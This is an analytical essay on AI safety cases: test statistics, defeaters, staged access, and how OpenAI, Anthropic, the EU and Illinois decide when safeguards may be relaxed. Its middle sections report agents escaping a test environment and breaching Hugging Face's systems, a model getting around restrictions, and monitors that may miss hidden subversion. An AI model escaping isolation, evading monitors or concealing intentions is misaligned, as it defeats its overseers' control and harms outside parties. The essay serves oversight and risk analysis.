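Suppose a chatbot passes 29,956 tests, of which 300 are attempts to trick it. Its failure rate on ordinary traffic is below 0.01% with 95% confidence. But an attacker sends only tricks, and the 300 passes show only that the failure rate on tricks is below about 1%. The attacker also doesn't choose tricks at random. If one in 10,000 random attempts works, a program that makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. The attacker can then reuse and publish that trick, which will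 work close to 100% of the time. A bound based on random tests therefore doesn't apply to someone who searches for failures, although a developer can measure how long the search takes, as in the earlier safeguards case.

Tests may also be correlated. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a self-driving car that meets a sudden change in conditions and makes a series of mistakes. For the refund agent, a new scam might produce a long run of wrong approvals. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time overall but its mistakes come in runs that average 100, auditors who check 29 decisions in a row will find no mistakes 87% of the time, instead of the 5% the formula gives for independent tests. They can avoid this by choosing decisions at random from a whole month.

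An AI developer often can't fix the problem so easily, because the data lacks the necessary variety. Anthropic's 10,000 or so disguised requests, for example, came from only 25 questions. If a classifier had blocked every request, and the requests had been independent, the result would have supported a failure rate below 0.03%. If the question alone determined whether the classifier blocked a request, the result would have amounted to 25 tests and supported a rate below about 11%. The right bound is probably somewhere between these, but the number of prompts isn't enough to determine where.

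Salako and Zhao found that if an assessor doubts independence and has too little confidence before testing begins, a long run of successes will eventually lower the assessor's worst-case confidence. This happens because a run of successes fits both a reliable system and an unreliable one whose failures come in rare, long runs. The longer the run of successes, the more seriously the assessor has to take the possibility that the system is unreliable.

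A new model is also a different system, so its count of successful tests restarts at zero. Engineers can reuse old evidence if they can argue that the change made things no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example of self-driving cars moving to somewhat easier conditions. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, the worst-case confidence that the car meets its target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 from the old conditions raises it to about 89.9%, and further old evidence makes little difference.

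It is hard to defend the assumption that a new frontier model is no worse than its predecessor, because any new ability could create a kind of failure that the old model's record doesn't cover. If the new model is also better at recognising tests, passing the same number of them is weaker evidence than it was for the old model.

### Looking for defeaters

Running more tests won't fix any of these problems, because each is a flaw in the step from test results to the claim. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter way of writing safety cases that focuses on such flaws. Authors should record every defeater they can find and either answer it or explicitly accept the remaining risk. They can stop when no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion. Where possible, each step should also be deductive, so an author who divides a claim among five hazards needs evidence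 that there are only five.

Statistical testing is one example. An analyst reports that a system passed a certain number of tests. Almost any system will do that eventually if the testers ignore the failures, so the analyst has to claim that the successes were consecutive and that there were no other failures. A reviewer then asks how the testers knew that each result was correct. If their checking method worked on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed, its past success doesn't show that it can check results against the new requirements.

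If the refund agent's auditors notice only half of its wrong approvals, a 10% error rate will look like 5%, and the auditors will need 59 clean decisions instead of 29. AI developers who use another model to grade answers have the same problem, and they know less about what share of failures the grader misses.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want safety case authors to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. An agent with a 1% error rate passes the 29-decision test 75% of the time, and one with a 10% rate passes about 5% of the time, so the better agent is about 16 times as likely to pass. If mistakes come in runs of 100 and the auditors check consecutive decisions, it is only about 1.1 times as likely to pass, but the test report would look the same.

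Safety case authors tend to favour their own conclusion, so one proposal is for a separate team to write a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe. The countercase succeeds if it finds one strong defeater, meaning a doubt that undermines the safety case. In practice, the search for defeaters is often haphazard. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that they describe defeaters inconsistently and document them poorly. It proposes a standard card that records who raised a doubt, why it matters, how the safety case's author dealt with it and what risk remains. The card would show reviewers which doubts the author considered, but it can't show that the list is complete.

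A separate argument for the same conclusion can reduce doubt much more than further tests of one kind. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01%. But if half of each argument's doubt comes from a shared assumption, such as that the model can't hide its abilities, the chance that both are flawed is about 0.5%, so adding the second argument only halves the doubt. An inability argument based on tests shares few assumptions with an argument based on physical limits on what the model can reach, while two sets of behavioural tests may share most of their assumptions.

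### Whether anyone can put a number on confidence

If every step is deductive and the supporting claims are independent, an author can multiply the confidence in each claim to get the confidence in the conclusion. Twenty claims held with 99% confidence give about 82%, and twenty at 95% give only 36%. If the claims may be connected, the author can safely add up the doubts instead, so twenty claims with 1% doubt each leave at most 20% doubt about the conclusion. The confidence assigned to each claim is still somebody's judgement.

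More elaborate methods of calculating confidence in a safety case have been unreliable. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals and found that all of them could give implausible results after small changes to the proposals' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer to rate the strength of evidence as low, medium or high rather than give it a number, though they think trying a range of numbers can be instructive.

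In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyber misuse. They found confidence difficult to quantify, but thought that trying to do so could improve the safety case. In their own later paper on AI, Bloomfield and Rushby say bluntly that random testing, red-teaming and similar methods deliver "very low confidence", because nobody understands in detail how the models work and no theory connects what testers measure to what the safety case is meant to show.

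A developer can quantify confidence in a narrow claim, such as the refund agent's error rate on last month's requests. Nobody knows enough to give a precise figure for the claim that a frontier model won't cause a catastrophe, but rough numbers are still useful for checking whether a criterion is achievable. Suppose the chance that the safety argument is flawed is one in 1,000, which is optimistic by the standard of scientific papers. To meet a limit of one in ten million, the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument would have to be below one in 10,000. With Clymer and colleagues' limit of 0.1% and a 1% chance of a flaw, it would have to be below 10%. The developer can lower that chance without understanding the model any better, by restricting what the model could do if the argument were wrong.

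## Limiting access in stages when the hazard has no known ceiling

A developer that can't calculate how much harm a model could do can still limit what the model can reach. The developer gives the model very little access at first, studies how it behaves, and widens access if the evidence is good. At each stage, the restriction limits the possible harm, as the contents of the room did for the powder spill.

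The refund company could start by sending its agent only 100 requests a day and keeping the $50 cap. Even if every approval were wrong, it would lose at most $5,000 a day, which is under its $10,000 tolerance, so it needs no evidence about the agent at this stage. Once auditors have shown that the error rate is at most 10%, the company can raise the traffic to 2,000 requests a day.

The plan works under three conditions:

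- The restriction withstands the model. If the agent can raise its own daily limit, the $5,000 figure is wrong.
- Behaviour inside the restriction predicts behaviour outside it. Fraudsters might ignore an agent that handles 100 requests a day and go after one that handles 2,000.
- The developer can reverse each step. The company can cut the traffic again, but it may never recover money it has already paid out.

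An engineer can check a payment limit fairly easily, but events at OpenAI in 2026 showed that these conditions are much harder to meet for a frontier model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber skills in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the agents got past the isolation, set up unauthorised communication channels, and accessed systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, so isolation mattered more than in ordinary use.

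The incident showed that the agents could reach beyond the test environment, contrary to what had been assumed. Any worst-case estimate based on the contents of that environment was therefore too low.

A payment cap works however well or badly the agent judges refunds. Isolation may be less reliable when the model is more capable, because a model that is good at breaking into computer systems may also be good at breaking out of one. The tester has to set up the isolation before finding out how capable the model is. Isolation that is only strong enough for the expected result will fail if the model is more capable than expected, so the developer has to design it for the worst result the test could produce.

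Help Net Security reported that OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed jobs individually before letting them resume. It also expanded its monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

On 20 September the isolation failed again when a configuration mistake gave a model in training limited internet access, and the model contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI had spent part of August hardening its research environments and hiring or building red teams to attack them, so the mistake either went unnoticed during that work or was introduced later.

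Monitoring worked better, flagging the September breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the recorded July activity through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. The September result is better evidence because OpenAI already knew what the July attack looked like when it ran the replay.

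OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their environment or contact agents that should be out of reach. These models may find gaps in the isolation that people would miss. But the exercise tests the isolation only against today's strongest models, and the next one may be stronger. A misaligned model would also have a reason not to report a gap it found.

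### Whether good behaviour carries over

Stricter isolation makes a model's behaviour weaker evidence of how it would act with more access. For example, a model without internet access can't misuse the internet, so its good conduct provides little evidence about what it would do with a connection.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one task for a long time. OpenAI gave its employees limited use of the model, then suspended access after the model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. Tarre (2026) explains in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that the model's persistence let it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to do things users didn't want.

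Suppose each time a model meets an obstacle, there is a 0.1% chance that it gets around a restriction instead of stopping. In a test with five obstacles, the chance that this happens at least once is about 0.5%. In a days-long run with 500 obstacles, it is 39% (1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39). The model has the same disposition in both, so a developer who has tested it only on short tasks needs to allow for the extra opportunities in longer runs.

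OpenAI used the failures to write new tests and improve its safeguards, then restored limited access. Staged access worked here in that the failures happened among a few employees and OpenAI could withdraw the model. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz is less reassured. He thinks this kind of iteration can work if the developer uses each failure to find the underlying problem, but that if it only patches the failures it has seen, the model may still try to get around restrictions and will get better at it as it becomes more capable.

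OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors, who signed agreements on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
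- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

The last claim supports the one before it. If monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, a clean record from internal use may only mean that nobody noticed an attempt.

### Stopping a model and undoing its work

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job gets an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether that number still has permission. If OpenAI withdraws permission, the output stops within 35 seconds. The software refuses every request if Control Room becomes unavailable.

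The design is sensible because it doesn't rely on each researcher's code to shut itself down. But CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

Control Room's 35-second delay starts only when a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job. Under the rules it described in August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Its teams then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. A response could therefore take an hour, of which the 35 seconds would be about 1%. An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took more than a day to get from the escape to the breach, but too slow against a model that could do the damage in ten minutes.

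Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has done. OpenAI can't recall data that a model has sent to an outside computer. Even inside the company, a misaligned model may already have produced training data for another model or graded that model's answers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that OpenAI's training guidelines call for a way to trace all such uses, so that developers can remove the effects. A developer can also take the most reversible steps first, for example by letting a model read the company's code for some time before letting it change any.

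### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

Eight days after the September breach, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

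The Indian Express divides the guidelines into alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under alignment training, developers clean up training data and adjust the graders so that a model doesn't earn rewards by cheating. They also track how often the model recognises tests and set a rate of recognition that blocks further progress. Developers shouldn't give automated graders the model's written reasoning, because doing so could teach the model to hide its intentions.

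Developers check containment by attacking their own test environments with partly trained versions of the model from the current run. This makes the models used for testing more similar to the model that must be contained, though each exercise needs a safety analysis first. A live monitoring system should catch nearly all misaligned actions, alert someone on call, and pause the run automatically if nobody responds in time. Developers also keep the agents' transcripts in storage that neither people nor models can alter.

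Several senior managers, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which would give them a personal reason to take it seriously.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use inside the company or release to customers, so they are much narrower than the through-life safety case that Feakins and colleagues want. They still partly address the objection that AI safety cases start with a finished model, because a reviewer could stop a run before training is complete.

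In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz considers the guidelines far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about relying on a list of known risks. He wants an attempted escape to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, which is a good suggestion because failed attempts are the best available warning that one may succeed.

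Mowshowitz also quotes Sean Heelan, who objects that OpenAI treats training as something that must go ahead while the company tries to minimise incidents. Heelan would allow training only if the developer can guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. Mowshowitz thinks some expected damage is acceptable if OpenAI can easily pay for it and does, but he accepts that this doesn't apply if the damage is unbounded. For the most capable models, then, a promise of compensation can't replace the guarantee, and the September breach shows how hard that guarantee would be to give.

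### From research to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a three-stage process and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Published condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A closed environment with no live internet access | Isolation and monitoring | An approved safety case for jobs in which a model acts as an agent |
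| Internal deployment | Employees' work, including code and internal systems | Alignment, system controls and live monitoring | A safety review and an alignment evaluation that can block use |
| External deployment | Customers' tasks, and in some products their computers | Alignment and system controls | A safety review, plus the safeguards in the Preparedness Framework |

The safety argument changes as the model moves through these stages. During research, when OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment, it can assume that the model may be misaligned and argue that isolation and monitoring contain it. Once employees start using the model, it may have access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages and code, IT之家 reports. Isolation then provides much less protection, so the safety case depends more on the claim that the model behaves as intended.

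Widening access is a relaxation in the nuclear engineers' sense, and it needs new evidence. If OpenAI widened access because a model had caused no trouble in isolation, it would be relying on the kind of evidence that failed for its long-running model. The safety review has to establish how the model is likely to behave with access it has never had.

The capability thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the most specific conditions in the table. They define High and Critical capability, so an outside tester could check whether a model meets either definition.

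The conditions on safeguards and alignment depend much more on judgement. Under the framework, the test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra mentions an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, and the test in the November post is whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same results are sufficient. So the most testable criteria determine when OpenAI needs more protection, while the decision to widen access depends on standards that are harder to check.

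### Pauses and waiting periods

Developers also suspended training or access several times in 2026.

| When | What stopped | How it resumed, or will |
|---|---|---|
| By July | Employees' access to OpenAI's long-running model | Limited access after new tests and safeguards |
| August | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release, for two weeks | After OpenAI hardened its environments and expanded monitoring |
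| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Under new safety and security requirements |
| September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | On 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet |
| November to January | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | If Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security progress |

The restart date and the internet restriction in the September row come from the Russian news site The Insider.

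A pause limits the risk while it lasts, but it provides evidence only if the developer uses the time to gather some. It is more convincing if the developer has set the conditions for restarting beforehand. OpenAI says it was still setting the higher requirements for its largest run while that run was paused. About three weeks after the restart, one of its models in training reached the internet. The August improvements therefore hadn't made OpenAI's isolation reliable everywhere, though the incident doesn't show that the same run was at fault.

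Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was not a response to an incident. During the delay, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This was useful, but the number fixed doesn't measure how many serious issues remain. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January, so the decision to restart depends on its own judgement.

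Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new advanced model to help build its successors. If building a successor takes six months, the wait adds about 8% to that time. The wait would matter much more if AI cut the building time to a week. However fast the models became, the wait would limit a series of models, each helping to build the next, to at most 26 a year (365 ÷ 14 ≈ 26).

This upper bound doesn't depend on how the models behave, but it limits only the number of steps, not how much more capable each model is than the last. It also covers only one company, and Anthropic has to decide which updates count as a new model. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would allow four to six steps a year and leave much more time to test each model.

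### Limits on capability

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable the models themselves become relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each one.

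OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a passage has n tokens, and the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the product is 0.0625. The perplexity is the square root of the product's inverse, 16, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

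Perplexity is an attractive basis for a limit because a developer can measure it throughout pretraining, long before it can test the finished model's ability to attack a network. The developer could therefore stop training before crossing the limit.

Comparing perplexity across companies is harder. Suppose two models give the same passage an overall probability of 1 in 2^400, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 200. They predict the passage equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 16 and the second has a perplexity of 4. Developers would have to agree on the text and adjust for how each model divides it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that comparison is difficult and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.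 The perplexity figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

A perplexity limit therefore can't cap harm the way a physical limit can. Nobody knows how to convert a perplexity into a maximum number of deaths, and the harm a model can do may grow while its perplexity stays the same. Better software around the model can raise its performance, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. A developer could also run a million copies instead of a thousand, or connect the model to a laboratory.

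The limit could still keep a safety case within the range its evidence covers. If a developer has shown that its isolation and monitoring work for models up to a certain capability, the limit stops the developer from relying on that evidence for a much stronger model. The limit resembles a reactor's licensed power, which the operator may raise after new analysis as long as the calculated cladding temperature stays under a fixed maximum.

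OpenAI's proposal needs a fixed standard of this kind. The company suggests that the first should cover monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves the plan out. Monitorability is a sensible place to start because OpenAI finds that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and its later stages of access depend on monitoring.

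Pachocki had suggested in an essay on 22 November that one milestone might be a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters found that his proposal didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The 30 November post didn't specify these either. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

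A usable standard might require monitors to catch at least 99% of sabotage attempts that testers plant in a model's work. Developers could then compare results before and after each increase in capability. The figure would cover only the kinds of sabotage the testers thought to plant, so developers would still need to restrict what the model could do if it found another kind.

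## Who decides that an assumption may be relaxed

In May 2025, the month Anthropic first had to meet its ASL-3 security standard, it relaxed the standard to exclude theft of a model's weights by any sophisticated company insider. The standard had previously covered theft by most insiders. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company was worried about large numbers of people getting weapons advice from an unguarded model. It considered a jailbreak more likely than a theft to cause this, and thought few employees would be capable of the theft. This reasoning may be correct, but Anthropic wrote the standard, changed it, and then judged that it had met it.

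A developer that relaxes an assumption usually has a conflict of interest, because it gains a product or saves the cost of a safeguard, and it also chooses the tests, runs them and decides whether the results are good enough. Even without cheating, it can mislead itself. If each of five reasonable tests has an independent 30% chance of making a dangerous model look safe, a team that keeps testing until one result is reassuring will pass such a model up to 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83).

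Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Some managers at OpenAI can veto a training run, but they work for the developer. METR can object to Anthropic's decisions when it reviews the company's risk reports, but it can't stop a release.

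### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) blamed this safety case for missing the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

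The Nimrod safety case took four years to produce, but the Haddon-Cave review called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool", as quoted in Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. They missed the main dangers, despite earlier incidents that should have alerted them. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave concluded that proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230.

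Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence than it seems. Even thirty years without such a loss would show with 95% confidence only that these losses happen less than about once every ten years, by the same calculation as for a run of successful tests. That record would also apply only to aircraft in the same condition, and these aircraft were getting older.

The people who wrote the safety case were justified in starting out confident, but they should not have let that confidence determine how hard they looked for hazards. A safety case written this way adds nothing to what its writers already believed. An AI developer whose last ten models caused no disaster could easily make the same mistake with the eleventh.

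The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, so appointing one is not enough. In December 2009 Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority under a senior officer.

### Three sets of rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Anthropic's policy and a new Illinois law all leave the initial decision to the developer. They differ in what the developer has to show and in what happens if the decision was wrong.

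| Rules | Who may relax an assumption | On what evidence | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The developer | Its risk assessment, with a safety margin | The developer must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model. The European Commission can also act |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A risk report | Mostly Anthropic's own judgement, with a commitment to delay in two situations |
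| Illinois law | The developer, within its published framework | Whatever the framework requires | An adverse audit or a fine may push the developer to comply |

### The EU code's safety margin

The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to general-purpose models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. Companies don't have to sign it. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, access to a model, or a recall.

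Companies that sign the code decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, but they have to document and justify their decision. For each of the main risks, they define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They then compare the model with these tiers, leaving a safety margin that has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that underestimated it, and safeguards that people get around. A company may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable with the margin included. If it isn't, or soon won't be, the company has to reduce the risk and repeat the assessment.

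The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Suppose the dangerous tier starts at a score of 80 and a model scores 55. If the company allows 10 points for weak elicitation and 10 for later improvements, the adjusted score is 75 and the model passes. With 15 points for each, it would reach 85 and fail. The test results don't determine which allowance is right. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), an outline for companies that follow the code, likewise calls for "appropriate safety margins".

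A fixed number might not be much better. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer, so its tests had to leave room for a model to be scaled up six times before it became dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that its tests in one domain hadn't been designed to establish this buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It removed the figure from the policy because nobody could yet predict capability growth that precisely. That reason was a fair description of the science, but the change left Anthropic to choose the size of the margin, even though it benefits from a small one.

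The code normally expects companies to use state-of-the-art methods, but it accepts simpler ones that conclusively rule out a risk. A company with a true upper bound, like the refund company's payment cap, could therefore avoid the argument over margins.

### Pausing and risk reports at Anthropic

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.

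The policy now commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model:

- Anthropic has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has that lead.
- Every competitor with such a model has strong protections, and Anthropic's are worse.

The most likely situation is probably a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, and the policy does not commit Anthropic to delaying in that case. Since April the policy has included an explicit statement that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but any company can already do that.

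The person who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy defends it in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing partly that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. In a discussion of the same title on another forum, LessWrong, a commenter called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one massive. Both could be right. A promise that a company would break under pressure provides little protection, but the old one at least let outsiders ask whether Anthropic had kept it.

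In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. If the case depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must approve it too.

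Anthropic has to get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to judge the risk, or if the trust asks for one. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. They see nearly everything and can publish their disagreements, but they can't overrule the decision.

The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. It depends on whether AI has automated Anthropic's research, a threshold the company revised in April and again in July. One way to reach it is for AI to double the overall rate of progress. If AI tripled the speed of research but a chip shortage cut it to a third, overall progress would be unchanged, and under the July wording the model would not have crossed the threshold this way. It could still cross it by being able to replace all the company's researchers. The new wording suits Anthropic's aim of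 detecting runaway acceleration, but the same threshold determines when the company has to delay or bring in reviewers. The NRC, by contrast, kept its temperature limit fixed while it changed the method of calculation.

Anthropic can also weaken a safeguard before reporting the change. A risk report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may be six months away, so outsiders could wait about seven months to learn of a change.

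### What Illinois auditors will check

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The strictest duties fall on frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" every year (DLA Piper, 2026, quoting the Act). The auditor reports whether the developer has complied with the rules on safety frameworks and recommends improvements.

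The law addresses some obvious ways to influence an auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) explains that the auditor's pay can't depend on the result, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the auditor sees unredacted documents. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

A larger limitation is that the audit checks whether the developer "substantially complied", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), with a framework the developer writes itself. If the developer raises its danger threshold from 80 to 90, a model that scores 85 will comply. The audit can catch broken promises but may easily pass a developer that promises little.

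Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic already has two documents, its scaling policy and a separate framework for a similar California law. If it also writes a separate framework for Illinois, the audit may not cover the policy that actually guides its decisions.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) lists maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

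Incident reports may be more useful for restoring an assumption that has been relaxed. From January 2027, developers have to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. They also have to send quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). For example, if a developer reported that a model had escaped its test environment, that would be a reason to stop assuming the environment was secure, without waiting for the next annual audit.

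### Whether imperfect commitments help

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends starting with weak rules. Nuclear risk assessments cover a limited set of accidents that could damage the core, whereas AI might cause harm in many poorly understood ways. Mature methods could take decades to develop. He therefore wants companies to release, use and improve their safety commitments as they would early versions of a product. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its commitments and whether it lists and eventually resolves the open questions.

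Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes made it stricter, such as the one that allowed the trust to request outside reviews. Others removed the sixfold buffer and the commitment to pause. The number of revisions is therefore a poor measure of progress unless someone also records whether each change made the policy stricter or weaker. A company that weakens a safety commitment may get no feedback until something goes wrong, unlike a software company whose customers complain when it releases a worse product.

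Greenblatt worries that people who set out to argue that a model is safe will look for support and stop looking for problems, as the Nimrod team did. He also thinks some researchers are designing tests that would count in favour of a model if it passed but wouldn't change anyone's decision if it failed. He would prefer companies to report the risks they find, especially since he doubts they can make strong safety cases in time. Anthropic's new reports are closer to this because the company's policy commits it to investigating the case for risk, but people who want to proceed still make the decision at the end.

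Clymer found that working on safety cases helped him notice dangers that tests would miss, such as a rare fault that turns one copy of a model hostile and then spreads because that copy persuades the others. Assurance engineers such as Bloomfield and Rushby would add that a properly written case includes a search for defeaters, which are reasons its argument might fail. For example, a separate team told to prove the Nimrod aircraft unsafe would have had no reason to accept that it was "safe anyway".

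The engineers' reply is convincing about the method, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A developer that employs both teams and decides which doubts count as answered can still dismiss the inconvenient ones. Publishing the opposing case, or giving it to someone who can stop the release, would make this harder.

### Testers with the power to block

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the US government to have the authority to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory safety tests. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that he compared this with how the government regulates aircraft. On 30 November he went further and proposed five principles for legislation. *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that government agencies or licensed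 third parties would run the tests, and that developers would also have to assess the risks of training and internal use. The rules could block a model's training as well as its use if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safeguards.

This would take the final decision away from the company that profits from it, which none of the three existing sets of rules does beforehand. Companies would also remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed the rules, so they would still have a reason to look for further problems after passing the tests.

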